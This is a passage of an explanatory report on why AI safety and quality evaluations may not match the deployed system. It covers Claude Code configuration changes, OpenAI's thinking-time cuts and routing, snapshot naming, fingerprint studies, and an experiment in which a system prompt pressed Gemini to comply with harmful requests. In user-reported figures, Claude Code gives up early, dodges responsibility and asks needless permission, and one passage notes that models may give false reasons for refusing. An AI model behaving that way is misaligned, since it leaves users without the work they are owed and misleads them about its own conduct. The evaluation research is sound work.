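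The length limit slipped through because the first set of evaluations was too narrow.

### What a test through the API would have shown

Anthropic says that the API, through which developers send requests directly to a model, was unaffected. Developers who use it write their own system prompt, choose the effort and decide how much history to send. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 through the API at high effort in February could have repeated the test on 1 April and found the same result, give or take chance. That result would have been right about the API and wrong about Claude Code, where the default was now medium and resumed sessions were losing their reasoning. (The statement covers only direct requests. People who ran Claude Code itself with an API key had the medium default too, as the changelog entry of 7 April makes clear.)

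Until 16 April, the February result still applied fairly well to Claude Code users who had chosen high effort themselves and worked in fresh sessions. But outsiders could not have identified that group at the time, because they did not know about the bug.

Anthropic's account covers only coding quality. It reports no tests of refusals or unauthorised actions under the changed configurations, so the case does not show whether Claude Code also became less safe.

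### What users measured and suspected

Some customers tried to measure the decline themselves. Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without reading it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that, by her count, the number of times Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day.

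Her figures on reasoning are the least reliable. She reported that its depth had fallen by about 67% by late February. Cherny replied that the model reasoned as before, but Claude Code had begun to hide the reasoning from the interface, so the files saved on users' computers no longer contained it. He also named two changes that did affect reasoning. Opus 4.6 had set its own thinking time since 9 February, and the medium default took effect in early March, too late to explain a drop in February. His objection does not apply to the counts of tool calls and abandoned tasks, which can be made without seeing the reasoning. But those counts come from one team, whose work may also have changed over those months.

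Other numbers are harder to use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but describes the method only by listing what the firm tracked. She also cites tests by another firm, Veracode, but these compare models and show almost no difference. Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks and Opus 4.1 in 51%.

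Many users thought Anthropic was misleading them. Before 23 April, its executives had responded to complaints by citing changes made for speed and token use, which they said the changelog had announced. Cherny explained the effort change this way while the caching bug was still active. Nolan also describes widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power and had reduced quality to save it. The company told her that demand had strained its infrastructure, but it denies ever degrading its models on purpose. Lower effort and shorter requests do save computing power, so the suspicion has some basis. But Anthropic announced the lower effort in a dialog, which a company trying to hide the change would be unlikely to do, and discarding reasoning on every turn raised costs by making the cache less useful.

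### The server bugs of 2025

The bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 were in Anthropic's servers, so they affected the API as well. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. When it began on 5 August, it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.

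A routing error that affects a small share of requests can affect a large share of users. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). The actual risks were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got many poor answers and others got none.

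For the same reason, an average score could hardly have revealed the bug in its first weeks. On a test with one request per question, misrouting 0.8% of requests cannot lower the score by more than 0.8 points, even if every misrouted answer is wrong. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so an evaluator using Google's service would almost certainly have seen no sign of the bug.

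The other two bugs affected the choice of tokens. From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. This affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third bug was in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong candidates on Google's chips. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault. In late August engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, and the most probable token was then sometimes excluded. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

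The company's evaluations missed these problems as well, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not reported. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, Anthropic told users on its incident page *Model output quality* (2025) that it had found the causes. In 2026 the full explanation came about seven weeks after the first change, as Rajesh Jethwa, technology chief of a consultancy, pointed out to the trade publication LeadDev.

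### The promised controls

After the 2025 bugs Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. In 2026 it could confirm at once that the API was sound, which may mean that these checks worked. But a check of the servers cannot reveal a fault in what Claude Code sends to them. The promises of April 2026 concern the product itself:

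- More of the staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
- Every change to its system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations on each model, and engineers will keep testing the effect of single lines.
- Instructions meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make Claude less capable will have a trial period, wider evaluation and a gradual release.
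- Anthropic will improve its code-review tool and explain product decisions on X and GitHub.

Most of these controls operate inside the company, and no outside body appears to have checked them. Public records show only what Anthropic has announced since. When it launched Opus 4.8 in late May, Anthropic stated that the default effort was high. In August it added a "Concise" style that applies only when users select it, whereas in April it had imposed brevity on everyone. The changelog now mentions at least some new instructions to the model, such as one in August about the use of account email addresses, but readers cannot tell whether it lists them all.

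In November 2026 Anthropic announced two changes similar to those that had caused problems that spring. On 3 November it changed which effort level applies to helper agents that run on a different model from the main conversation. The next day it warned that Claude Code could now drop the model's earlier thinking when users resumed certain old conversations. The March bug had a similar effect, but this time Anthropic disclosed the change in the changelog.

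On 6 November the company also added a setting that stops Claude Code from fetching feature flags, the remote switches a provider uses to turn functions on or off for particular users. An outside evaluator can use this setting to keep the configuration more stable during a test. The result then applies to Claude Code with its built-in defaults, which may differ from the configuration people get when they leave the flags on.

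## Changes to thinking time in ChatGPT and Codex in 2026

OpenAI reduced thinking time in ChatGPT in January 2026 and did not list the change in its release notes for 25 days. When Anthropic made a similar cut to Claude Code's default effort in March, it told users in a dialog. In July, users suspected OpenAI of another cut, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

### The GPT-5.2 cuts of January and February

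People who selected GPT-5.2 Thinking, ChatGPT's reasoning model at the time, could set its thinking time to Light, Standard (the default) or Extended, in order from shortest to longest. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened Standard and Light on 10 January because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update shortened Extended by mistake. On 3 February OpenAI made another small cut to Standard, and on 4 February it returned Extended to its earlier level.

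The mistake affected people who had opted out of the default to get slower, more thorough answers. For 25 days, the option they had chosen kept the same label but gave them less thinking than before.

OpenAI covered all three dates in a single release-note entry on 4 February. Its entries of 22 and 29 January covered the model's personality and the retirement of older models, not thinking time. OpenAI therefore first informed users through the notes 25 days after the first cut and one day after the second. The day after the restoration, an OpenAI employee wrote on Hacker News that the faster defaults were "now" in the release notes and that OpenAI had restored Extended after users pointed out the drop. Some users had thus noticed the error before the company disclosed it.

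Results from a December test of Extended would not have applied during those 25 days, and results from a test on 20 January would have applied only in that period. OpenAI gave no figures for the size of the cuts or their effect on answers, so nobody outside the company could adjust older results to account for the cuts.

Users can't tell from the wait alone how much a model thought, because the wait also depends on how fast the model generates tokens. In *GPT 5.2 Extended thinking webchat has unworkably slow token (4 tps) generation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that similar tasks now took 10 to 15 minutes instead of 30 at Heavy, an even longer thinking setting for Pro subscribers. The user could not tell whether the model had sped up or was reasoning less. The thread also mentions speeds of 4 and later 14 tokens per second. Thirty minutes of thinking at 4 tokens per second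 produces 7,200 tokens, which would take less than nine minutes at 14, so speed alone could explain the shorter wait.

### What OpenAI keeps fixed and what it adjusts

OpenAI routinely runs experiments to find the best balance between quality and speed, and changes the default thinking time to match. It tunes each model separately, so "Standard" on one model is not comparable with "Standard" on the next. The employee on Hacker News wrote that OpenAI made the January cut in response to complaints about waiting, not to save money. Outsiders can't check the motive, but OpenAI intended to leave the longer setting available to anyone who wanted it.

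The same employee wrote that OpenAI does not change a model's weights or behaviour over time in the API, except under model names that are meant to switch to newer versions. Bugs and tiny differences in arithmetic between machines can still affect answers. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI may change a tool, the system prompt or the default thinking time, or run an A/B test, which gives groups of users different versions and compares the results. The employee denied that OpenAI reduces quality at busy hours or deliberately weakens models after launch, but conceded that the company does not log every small change.

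To the extent that the API's dated model names stay fixed, a test through the API is easier to repeat than one in ChatGPT, but it is weaker evidence of how ChatGPT behaves. During an A/B test, two people with the same ChatGPT plan can have different configurations on the same day, and even a complete changelog would not show them which group they are in.

### The reported cut of July 2026

OpenAI brought GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT on 9 July. Some users soon complained that its highest reasoning mode used up their allowance much faster than GPT-5.5 had. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* reports that OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux acknowledged that the most expensive settings were too easy to reach. The company was adjusting the defaults and the menu of models. In a 12 July post quoted by Willison (2026), Sottiaux announced that OpenAI was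 rolling out changes to make Sol more efficient "across the board" and would publish the exact impact later.

Users then reportedly found that a hidden value called "juice", which they believed controlled how much the model reasons, had fallen from 960 to 128 at Sol's max setting. Sottiaux reportedly replied that experiments had temporarily changed the value and that OpenAI had restored it. This account rests on a republished article, without Sottiaux's original statement or a report from an established news outlet to confirm it. The July entries of OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* do not mention the value.

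The 12 July announcement makes some change to reasoning plausible, but a provider can also make a model more efficient without shortening its reasoning. For example, OpenAI has described using a small draft model that proposes several tokens at a time, which Sol then checks together. Improvements to the draft model raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

A different change from the same days is better documented. On 13 July, Sol's usable context window in Codex, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, shrank from 353,400 to 258,400 tokens. *The 272K Reality* (Vaughan, 2026), a post about Codex on Vaughan's personal blog, cites public bug reports that give these figures. Five days later, OpenAI described the smaller window as a correction in its Codex release notes. When a session fills the window, Codex has the model summarise the conversation and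 continue from the summary, so a smaller window means more frequent summaries. OpenAI's tests in 2025 had shown that Codex does worse as the number of summaries in a session grows. A programmer who noticed worse results in mid-July may have been seeing this effect, even if the model's reasoning had not changed.

Response times don't separate the two. Vaughan reproduces one user's log, in which the average request took 18 seconds on 12 July and 59 seconds on 19 July. Less reasoning should have made requests faster, but heavy server demand could have hidden that.

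Personal impressions are even harder to interpret. In the forum thread *5.6 SOL should be renamed 5.6 SOL drift edition*, someone who used Sol for research wrote that on 14 and 15 July it still gave long, orderly answers but seemed to reason less well. The dates fit the story about juice, but this person was using the High setting, not max, and did not describe a controlled test.

### Why a model's report of its own settings is weak evidence

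Anyone can ask a language model for its juice value, but the model cannot inspect the server it runs on. It answers from its training and the text it has received. The model may copy the value correctly if OpenAI has written it into that text. Otherwise, it may still produce a plausible number, especially when the question suggests one.

Even a correct copy would not show how much the model reasoned. OpenAI could have changed the scale, for instance, so that 128 now means as much thinking as 960 did before. And although 128 is 87% less than 960, the loss of quality may be far smaller. In its launch post for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that Sol beat Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, by 13.1 points in the headline result and by 11.4 points at medium reasoning. Sol therefore scored only 1.7 points lower at the medium setting.

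Such reports are more convincing when many people ask a neutral question in fresh conversations and all get the same unusual number, then all get a different one from a certain day onward. A model that was making up numbers would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so the pattern would be good evidence that the hidden text had changed, but not that the answers had become worse.

To settle that, a tester would have to run the same tasks at both values on the same day, with the same weights, prompt, tools and context window. The order should be random, and the graders should not know which value produced which answer. If the setting has a large effect on the amount of reasoning, a few dozen runs would probably reveal it in the token counts. An effect on quality takes more runs to detect. The tester would need about 390 runs at each value to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success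 rate from 60% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level.

OpenAI could do this easily, but ordinary users cannot set the value directly. They could instead have run a fixed set of tasks before, during and after the suspected change, both on the model in question and on a second model whose settings had stayed the same. If both models had got worse, the cause would more likely have been something they shared, such as the harness. This method only works for people who started testing before the change.

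OpenAI's Codex team made comparisons of this kind in October 2025, after complaints that Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team first moved all staff to the setup that customers had and removed more than 60 feature flags, which left fewer differences to investigate. It then ran evaluations across program versions, hardware types and prompts, and with web search enabled. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. A bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of tokens affected less than 0.25% of sessions and made some answers switch language mid-sentence. Neither web search nor the prompt changes of the previous two months had made results worse. The team found no single large cause for the complaints, but it published few scores and did not report a comparison of reasoning settings.

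### Routing between models

ChatGPT can also change how much thinking a question gets by sending it to another model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began switching automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning. Paying users could still choose a model.

OpenAI also used its router for sensitive conversations. At first, when a user showed signs of acute distress, the router sent that part of the conversation to a reasoning model. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, and reported that it now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking. The router then began sending them to GPT-5 Instant, even when the user had selected another non-reasoning model. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore get answers from GPT-5 Instant in the kind of conversation that a safety test about distress would imitate. Testing GPT-4o through the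 API would have measured answers that such a user might never receive.

OpenAI also said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. This is more reliable than asking about "juice", because OpenAI has committed to providing the answer, but it helps only users who think to ask.

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of the free plan and the low-cost Go plan to reasoning, so they got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI said this gave them more choice, while Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described it as a way to save money, since many users would never open the menu. Gizmodo also linked it to the end of reasoning for sensitive conversations, but OpenAI's notes date that change to October. If most users stayed with the default, the average behaviour of free ChatGPT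 could shift even though neither model had changed, as in the earlier example of a product with two modes.

OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for its Plus and Pro plans on 14 September 2026. In its entry on the change, OpenAI said that ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety, but did not specify which requests trigger a switch or which model then answers.

Usage limits can also change which model a user gets. From March 2026, paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking continued with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. In July, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant Mini the fallback for GPT-5.5 Instant. Neither fallback model appeared in the model menu, so an evaluator had to use up an allowance to test GPT-5.5 Instant Mini in ChatGPT. An evaluator who stayed within the limits would have missed what the heaviest users got. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*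 warns that ChatGPT may continue with "another available model" after a user reaches a Thinking limit. The change was more open in Codex, which in November 2025 began to offer users a smaller model at 90% of their limit and let them decide whether to switch.

### Changes since August 2026

OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes from August to the end of October list no cut in thinking time at an existing level. This is only modest evidence that no cut occurred, since OpenAI does not log every small change. The company did change several models and defaults in that period.

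On 6 August, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a slider for the amount of thinking and an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the update applied only to ordinary chat. Codex and ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, kept the previous version, so from that day two versions of the model had the same name.

OpenAI added GPT-6 to ChatGPT on 7 October, and the model a user gets under that name depends on their plan and reasoning level. The Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans use GPT-6 Sol, except for the Pro reasoning option, which uses GPT-6 Astra. The Free and Go plans use GPT-6 Luna. On 16 October OpenAI announced faster responses from GPT-6 Pro and several agents that can work in parallel. It did not say whether the responses were faster because of the parallel work, less thinking or something else.

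Ten days later, OpenAI changed a default preset in ChatGPT Work for only some Plus and Pro users, who may now have GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort where others have GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. OpenAI did not identify these users in the release note.

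## Whether version names identify a fixed system

Most of the changes described so far affected people who used ChatGPT or Claude Code, where the company chooses which version of a model answers. Developers who use an API can instead request a particular version by name, and OpenAI and Anthropic both promise that such a version stays the same. That promise mainly covers the weights rather than the whole configuration, so evaluators who record only the version name cannot be sure that their claims will keep applying to the system for as long as the version exists.

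### How programmers keep track of versions

Ordinary programs also change constantly while keeping their names. To keep track, most programmers use Git, a version control system that records each saved state of a project as a "commit". Git names every commit by a hash of its contents. If anyone changes a single character in the project, the hash changes too, so nobody can alter a commit and keep its name. (Two different files could share a hash by accident, but with a hash of 256 bits the probability is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.)

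Hashes are hard to remember, so Git also allows ordinary names. A branch, such as "main", moves to the newest commit as work goes on. A tag, such as "v1.4.2", marks one commit, usually a release. Programmers normally leave a tag where it is, but someone with the right permissions can move or delete it. Ristea and Mavroudis describe tags as stable by convention and hashes as stable by design.

An application also depends on libraries that other people wrote. A developer who asks for "version 1.4 or later" of a library may get 1.4.2 in March and 1.5.0 in June, and the application may then behave differently even though nobody changed its code. A lockfile prevents this by listing the exact version of every library, usually with a hash, and the installer stops if a downloaded file doesn't match its hash.

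People read source code, but their computers run the program that a compiler produces from it. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files, for instance because their compilers differ. In a reproducible build, the same source always produces the same file, bit for bit. Outsiders can then compile the published source and check that the result has the same hash as the program the company distributes.

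Software versioning lets people work out which software a finding is about, though it doesn't make the software safe. When someone discloses a security flaw, for example, the public record lists the affected versions, and users can check whether theirs is among them. Nothing similar existed for xAI's Grok when reports emerged in late December 2025 that it could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of American state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

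### Aliases and snapshots

Providers of hosted models offer identifiers similar to Git's branches and tags, but none similar to its hashes. An alias works like a branch, because the provider may point it to a newer version. A snapshot, whose name usually includes a date, works like a tag, because it points to one version unless the provider changes it. Product names are less specific than either. "Claude Sonnet 3.5" referred to snapshots from both June and October 2024, and Anthropic's *Release Notes* list the October one as an upgrade.

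Anthropic explained in its 2025 documentation that it moves aliases to a new snapshot "typically within a week" of release, and recommended dated names for products that need consistent behaviour. Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes a request that returns the full model name that an alias refers to, so an evaluator can record that name on the day of the test.

It is often impossible to tell an alias from a snapshot by looking at it:

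| Name | What it leads to |
|---|---|
| sonnet (in Claude Code) | The latest Sonnet model |
| claude-sonnet-4-5 | The latest dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | One snapshot |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | One snapshot, although the name has no date |
| gpt-5.5 | By default, the snapshot gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 |
| gpt-5.6 | gpt-5.6-sol |
| gpt-5.6-sol | The only snapshot listed for GPT-5.6 Sol |
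| gpt-6-astra | The only snapshot listed for GPT-6 Astra |

Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the 4.6 generation. As a result, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias despite having the same format. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that the newer names point to whichever version is latest. In the same document, Anthropic promises that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID" and that any updated version gets a new name.

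OpenAI also seems to be moving toward undated names. *GPT-5.5* gives a dated default snapshot, but *GPT-5.6 Sol* and *GPT-6 Astra* each list a single undated name. The Sol and Astra pages both describe snapshots as a way to lock in a version "so that performance and behavior remain consistent". An undated name can be just as fixed as a dated one, but it is less useful in a published result because readers cannot tell from it when the version was made, and OpenAI has had two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in its own products since August. OpenAI also uses the word "snapshot" loosely. *Deprecations*, its list of models due for retirement, includes gpt-5.2-chat-latest among the snapshots.

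Google gave its customers less assurance that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview would stay the same model. In June 2026, a request to Google's API for a dated version, made for the LessWrong experiment, returned an error. The API accepted only the undated name, which Google can reassign to a newer version.

### What the promises leave out

Anthropic uses "configuration" in a narrower sense than this report's. In the same document, it says that the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the software that picks each token) can change while a model's name stays the same, occasionally causing "minor differences" in behaviour. It tells developers that if a stable model starts to behave unexpectedly, such a change is the most likely cause.

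The differences can be large. For example, requesting Sonnet 4 by its dated name did not protect developers from the server bugs of 2025. A new safety classifier could also change how often a product refuses requests, which many safety tests measure.

Default settings can change too. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic lowered the default value of a setting called top_p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models. The software draws each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least top_p, so a lower value excludes more of the unlikely ones. The new default rules out at most about 1% of the tokens that would have been drawn under the old one, or about five in a 500-token answer. Anthropic expected better answers and fewer errors when models use tools.

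Anthropic announced this change and explained how to reverse it. But a researcher who had never set top_p and repeated an old test under the same dated name would have run a slightly different test without noticing. Evaluators can avoid this problem by sending every setting explicitly, including reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, defaults to medium effort, so a test that doesn't specify effort will stay the same only if OpenAI keeps that default.

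### Response codes from OpenAI's servers

With each response, OpenAI's API can return a short code, called system_fingerprint, that is supposed to identify the configuration that served the request. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the underlying system had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code stays the same under one model name.

Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 codes from six model names, two aliases and four dated snapshots. They sent requests in batches of 100, about two batches a day for each name. Every request contained the same prompt and came from the same American account and internet address. The temperature was zero, which makes the model pick the most probable token, and the seed, which controls any remaining random choices, stayed the same. Since the researchers varied only the time, the variation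 in the codes must have come from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Kind | Different codes | Share of responses with the commonest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

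Two responses picked at random from the two months would have the same code at most 19% of the time for the steadiest name and at most 7% of the time for gpt-4.1. The dated snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned more codes than the alias gpt-4o, so a date in the name didn't guarantee fewer codes.

This is good evidence that OpenAI's serving setup varied a great deal under fixed names, but not that the models behaved differently. OpenAI has never documented exactly what the code covers, so a new one might mean a changed safety filter, or just a security patch or a different chip type that had no effect on the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed the codes, not the response text, so they cannot show that any two configurations were "materially different", as their definition of an unstable name requires. The study therefore shows that system_fingerprint is useless for confirming that a system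 is the same as before, but it leaves open whether OpenAI's snapshots are stable in the way that matters for an evaluation.

The totals also combine two months of data, so they do not show how many codes came from different servers running side by side and how many from one setup replacing another. The old snapshot may have only 37 codes because it runs on fewer machines, though that is a guess.

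The codes do seem to give some indication of which model answered. The alias gpt-4o had 137 codes and the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 had 129, with 121 in common. That fits OpenAI's documentation, which says the alias pointed to that snapshot at the time. Likewise, gpt-4.1 shared 156 codes with its dated version. The other two snapshots shared none with any other name in the study. A sudden change in the whole set of codes could have shown a developer that an alias had moved to another snapshot, but the code changed so often from one response to the next that repeating an evaluation after every change would have been impractical.

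OpenAI has marked even this field as deprecated, meaning that the company plans to drop it, and its newer Responses API does not return it.

### One Gemini name by two routes

The LessWrong experiment compared answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in June 2026 through two routes, Google's own API and OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. Each of 100 harmful requests went to both at the same time, with the same text and visible settings. A panel of graders judged 57% of the answers through OpenRouter harmful, compared with 12% of those from Google. The system prompt pressed the model to comply, so the results do not describe ordinary use.

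A stricter automatic count, which looked for a tag that the model was supposed to add when it accepted or refused a request, gave 57% and 6%. But 84 of the 100 answers from Google had no tag, so this count missed any of them that complied. The panel's 12% is therefore the better figure for that route.

A control run makes it unlikely that the method produced the gap. The author sent the requests twice through OpenRouter and got usable answers both times for 83 of them. The model complied with 16 of these in each run, including nine it complied with only in the first run and nine only in the second. By the tag count, OpenRouter and Google differed on 51 requests, and OpenRouter's answer was the one that complied in all 51.

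OpenRouter offered two routes to the model, which it labelled Vertex and AI Studio after two Google services. Both reported the same dated version, gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219. On 23 June, by the tag count, the model complied with 27% of requests on the Vertex route and 2% on the AI Studio route. Missing tags again lowered the second figure, which the author thinks should be nearer 6% or 7%. The author also collected five answers on each route for 20 of the requests, and the gap remained, at 23% on Vertex and 2% on AI Studio.

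Nobody outside the companies knows what caused it. Google's optional content filters probably didn't, because switching them off made no real difference to the answers from its own API. On that API, 73% of the refusals cited a rule about strict refusal that was not in the author's prompt. The figure was about 11% on the AI Studio route and zero on the Vertex route. Google may add a hidden instruction on some routes but not others, or the model may have invented the rule, since language models often give false reasons for their behaviour.

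Results under the dated name also changed over time. Measured by the tag count, compliance through OpenRouter was 57% on both 11 and 14 June, then 35%, 39% and 19%, within twelve days. With 100 requests per run, chance would almost never produce a fall from 57% to 19%.

A change in routing could explain part of this. If about two thirds of the requests on the last day went to the Vertex route and the rest to AI Studio, the rates of 27% and 2% would average 19%. But no mixture of 27% and 2% gives 57%. At least one of the routes may have changed since 11 June, a third route may have answered the earlier requests, or OpenRouter may have altered what it passed on to Google, which the author had no way to see.

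These results cover one model and one intermediary. The route labels are OpenRouter's, and nobody has confirmed that they correspond to the Google services they name. Apart from the small repeat test, most of the comparisons used a single answer per request. The size of the gap between the routes also depended on the prompt. On the Vertex route, changing one statement about how the conversation would be used cut compliance from 24% to 4%, while the AI Studio route stayed at or below 2% with either wording. An evaluator who used only the second wording would have found little difference between the routes.

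The fall over twelve days doesn't prove that Google broke a promise either. The dated name came from OpenRouter, and Google did not offer it to its own customers, so it is unclear whether Google meant it to identify a fixed system. The experiment does show that two people can use the same version name in the same week and get very different rates of harmful answers. The author presents it as one example of how large the difference can be and does not estimate how common such differences are.

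### What a pinned version fixes

Pinning a version means requesting a snapshot by name instead of following an alias. If the provider keeps its word, this fixes the weights. That rules out one important cause of changed behaviour, the kind of retraining that made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025. Outsiders can't check that the weights are unchanged, because they have no hash to compare. With open models, anyone can download the weights and compute a hash, but that doesn't show which weights a hosting company has loaded. Attestation is meant to let outsiders verify this.

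Developers can fix another part of the configuration themselves by keeping their system prompt, tools, settings and harness in Git with the rest of their code. OpenAI plans to close its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November 2026 and advises developers to move the prompts into their own applications.

Users of a pinned version still can't see the provider's filters, routing, hardware, serving software or any instructions the provider adds. The filters and hidden instructions probably matter most for safety, because they can change refusals without changing anything else. A pinned version is therefore better evidence for some findings than for others. If a model could solve a set of chemistry problems in March, the same snapshot can very likely solve them in June, since its knowledge is in its weights. A refusal rate from March is less reliable, especially if the provider has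 since replaced a filter.

Test results can also depend on which provider is used to access a model. Many companies sell access to the same models, and some OpenAI models are available through Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a result from one provider doesn't automatically carry over to another, even under the same name. For example, a company that hosts an open model may have compressed it to save money. So that others can repeat a test, an evaluator should record the provider, the date and every setting along with the version name.

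### What pinning costs

A customer who pins a version also misses later improvements. Because Anthropic releases changed weights only under a new name, a model retrained to refuse a newly discovered kind of attack reaches pinned customers only when they switch. In an invented example, a company sends 10,000 requests a day and spends 30 days testing a new version that would lower the rate of harmful answers from 0.5% to 0.2%. The delay leads to 900 harmful answers that the new version would have prevented. If the new version were worse, as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was, the testing could keep it from reaching the company's users.

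A provider can block some attacks even for customers pinned to an old snapshot by replacing the filters around it. This is useful for safety but inconvenient for evaluators, because the supposedly unchanged version would then refuse requests it used to answer.

Providers also retire snapshots. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but it can retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. It reserves the right to act faster for safety or compliance reasons. The first GPT-5 snapshot, from August 2025, was scheduled to shut down in December 2026, after 16 months. In 2025 Anthropic gave ten weeks' notice for both snapshots of Claude Sonnet 3.5, the newer of which was due to be retired exactly a year after its release.

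Only the provider has a copy of a closed hosted model, so once it shuts down a snapshot, nobody outside the company can repeat an evaluation or settle a dispute about an old result. OpenAI scheduled gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the steadiest of the six names in the fingerprint study, to shut down on 23 October 2026, less than six months after the study ended. Ordinary software has had similar trouble. In 2016 the removal of a small library called left-pad from a public registry broke the builds of thousands of other programs, but anyone who had kept a copy could go on using it.

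Customers then have to test a replacement and move to it. OpenAI recommends that users of the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 switch to gpt-5.6-sol, which means replacing a dated version name with an undated one. Some developers may be able to keep an old model for longer by reserving dedicated computing capacity through OpenAI's sales team, but an academic who wants to check a published safety result is unlikely to have the budget for that.

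## What providers disclose about changes

A provider can replace a filter or add a hidden instruction without changing the version name, so outsiders depend on what the provider publishes to learn whether an old test result still applies. Most large providers publish release notes, retirement schedules and system cards, which report a model's safety tests at launch. They rarely publish anything that connects those tests to the system answering requests today.

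### The review of 13 providers

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, examined whether outsiders could make that connection from public documentation. It borrows the term "chain of custody" from criminal law, where it means the record of everyone who handled a piece of evidence before it reached the courtroom. For an AI system, the documentation must supply three things:

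- a versioned evaluated artifact, so that the safety report identifies exactly what the evaluators tested;
- a served-version identifier in the API, so that a developer can see which version answered a request;
- an account of when a change in behaviour leads to a new evaluation, or narrows what the provider claims on the basis of the old one.

None of the 13 providers (seven developers and six hosting companies) met the full criterion. Some may still have disclosed part of what it requires, since a provider fails if any one of the three parts is missing. But partial disclosure is of limited use. For example, if a safety report and an API response give the same version name, a reader still needs to know whether the provider repeats its tests when it replaces a filter.

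The paper also describes four small probes of live systems. One examined answers that redirect the user instead of refusing, such as giving a helpline number in response to a question about overdoses. A test that only counts refusals would misjudge such an answer. Another compared endpoints, the addresses to which developers send requests, that all served the open model DeepSeek V3. A third sent requests in different languages to a single deployment, and the last repeated requests over 30 days with random sampling turned off. Together they showed that behaviour can vary with the type of response, the host, the language and the date.

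The probes can't show why the answers varied. Two hosts of DeepSeek V3 might have compressed the weights differently, added different system prompts or filters, or used different serving software. The variation between languages may involve no change, because a model can learn to be more careful in one language than in another. Over 30 days, a provider might have updated the weights, or small differences in arithmetic between machines might have altered the answers. A tester who knew the exact configuration behind each answer could rule out most of these explanations.

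Providers can sometimes quickly explain a change that an outside monitor can only detect. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports that an outside monitoring service flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched to another hardware supplier.

### Where the chain breaks

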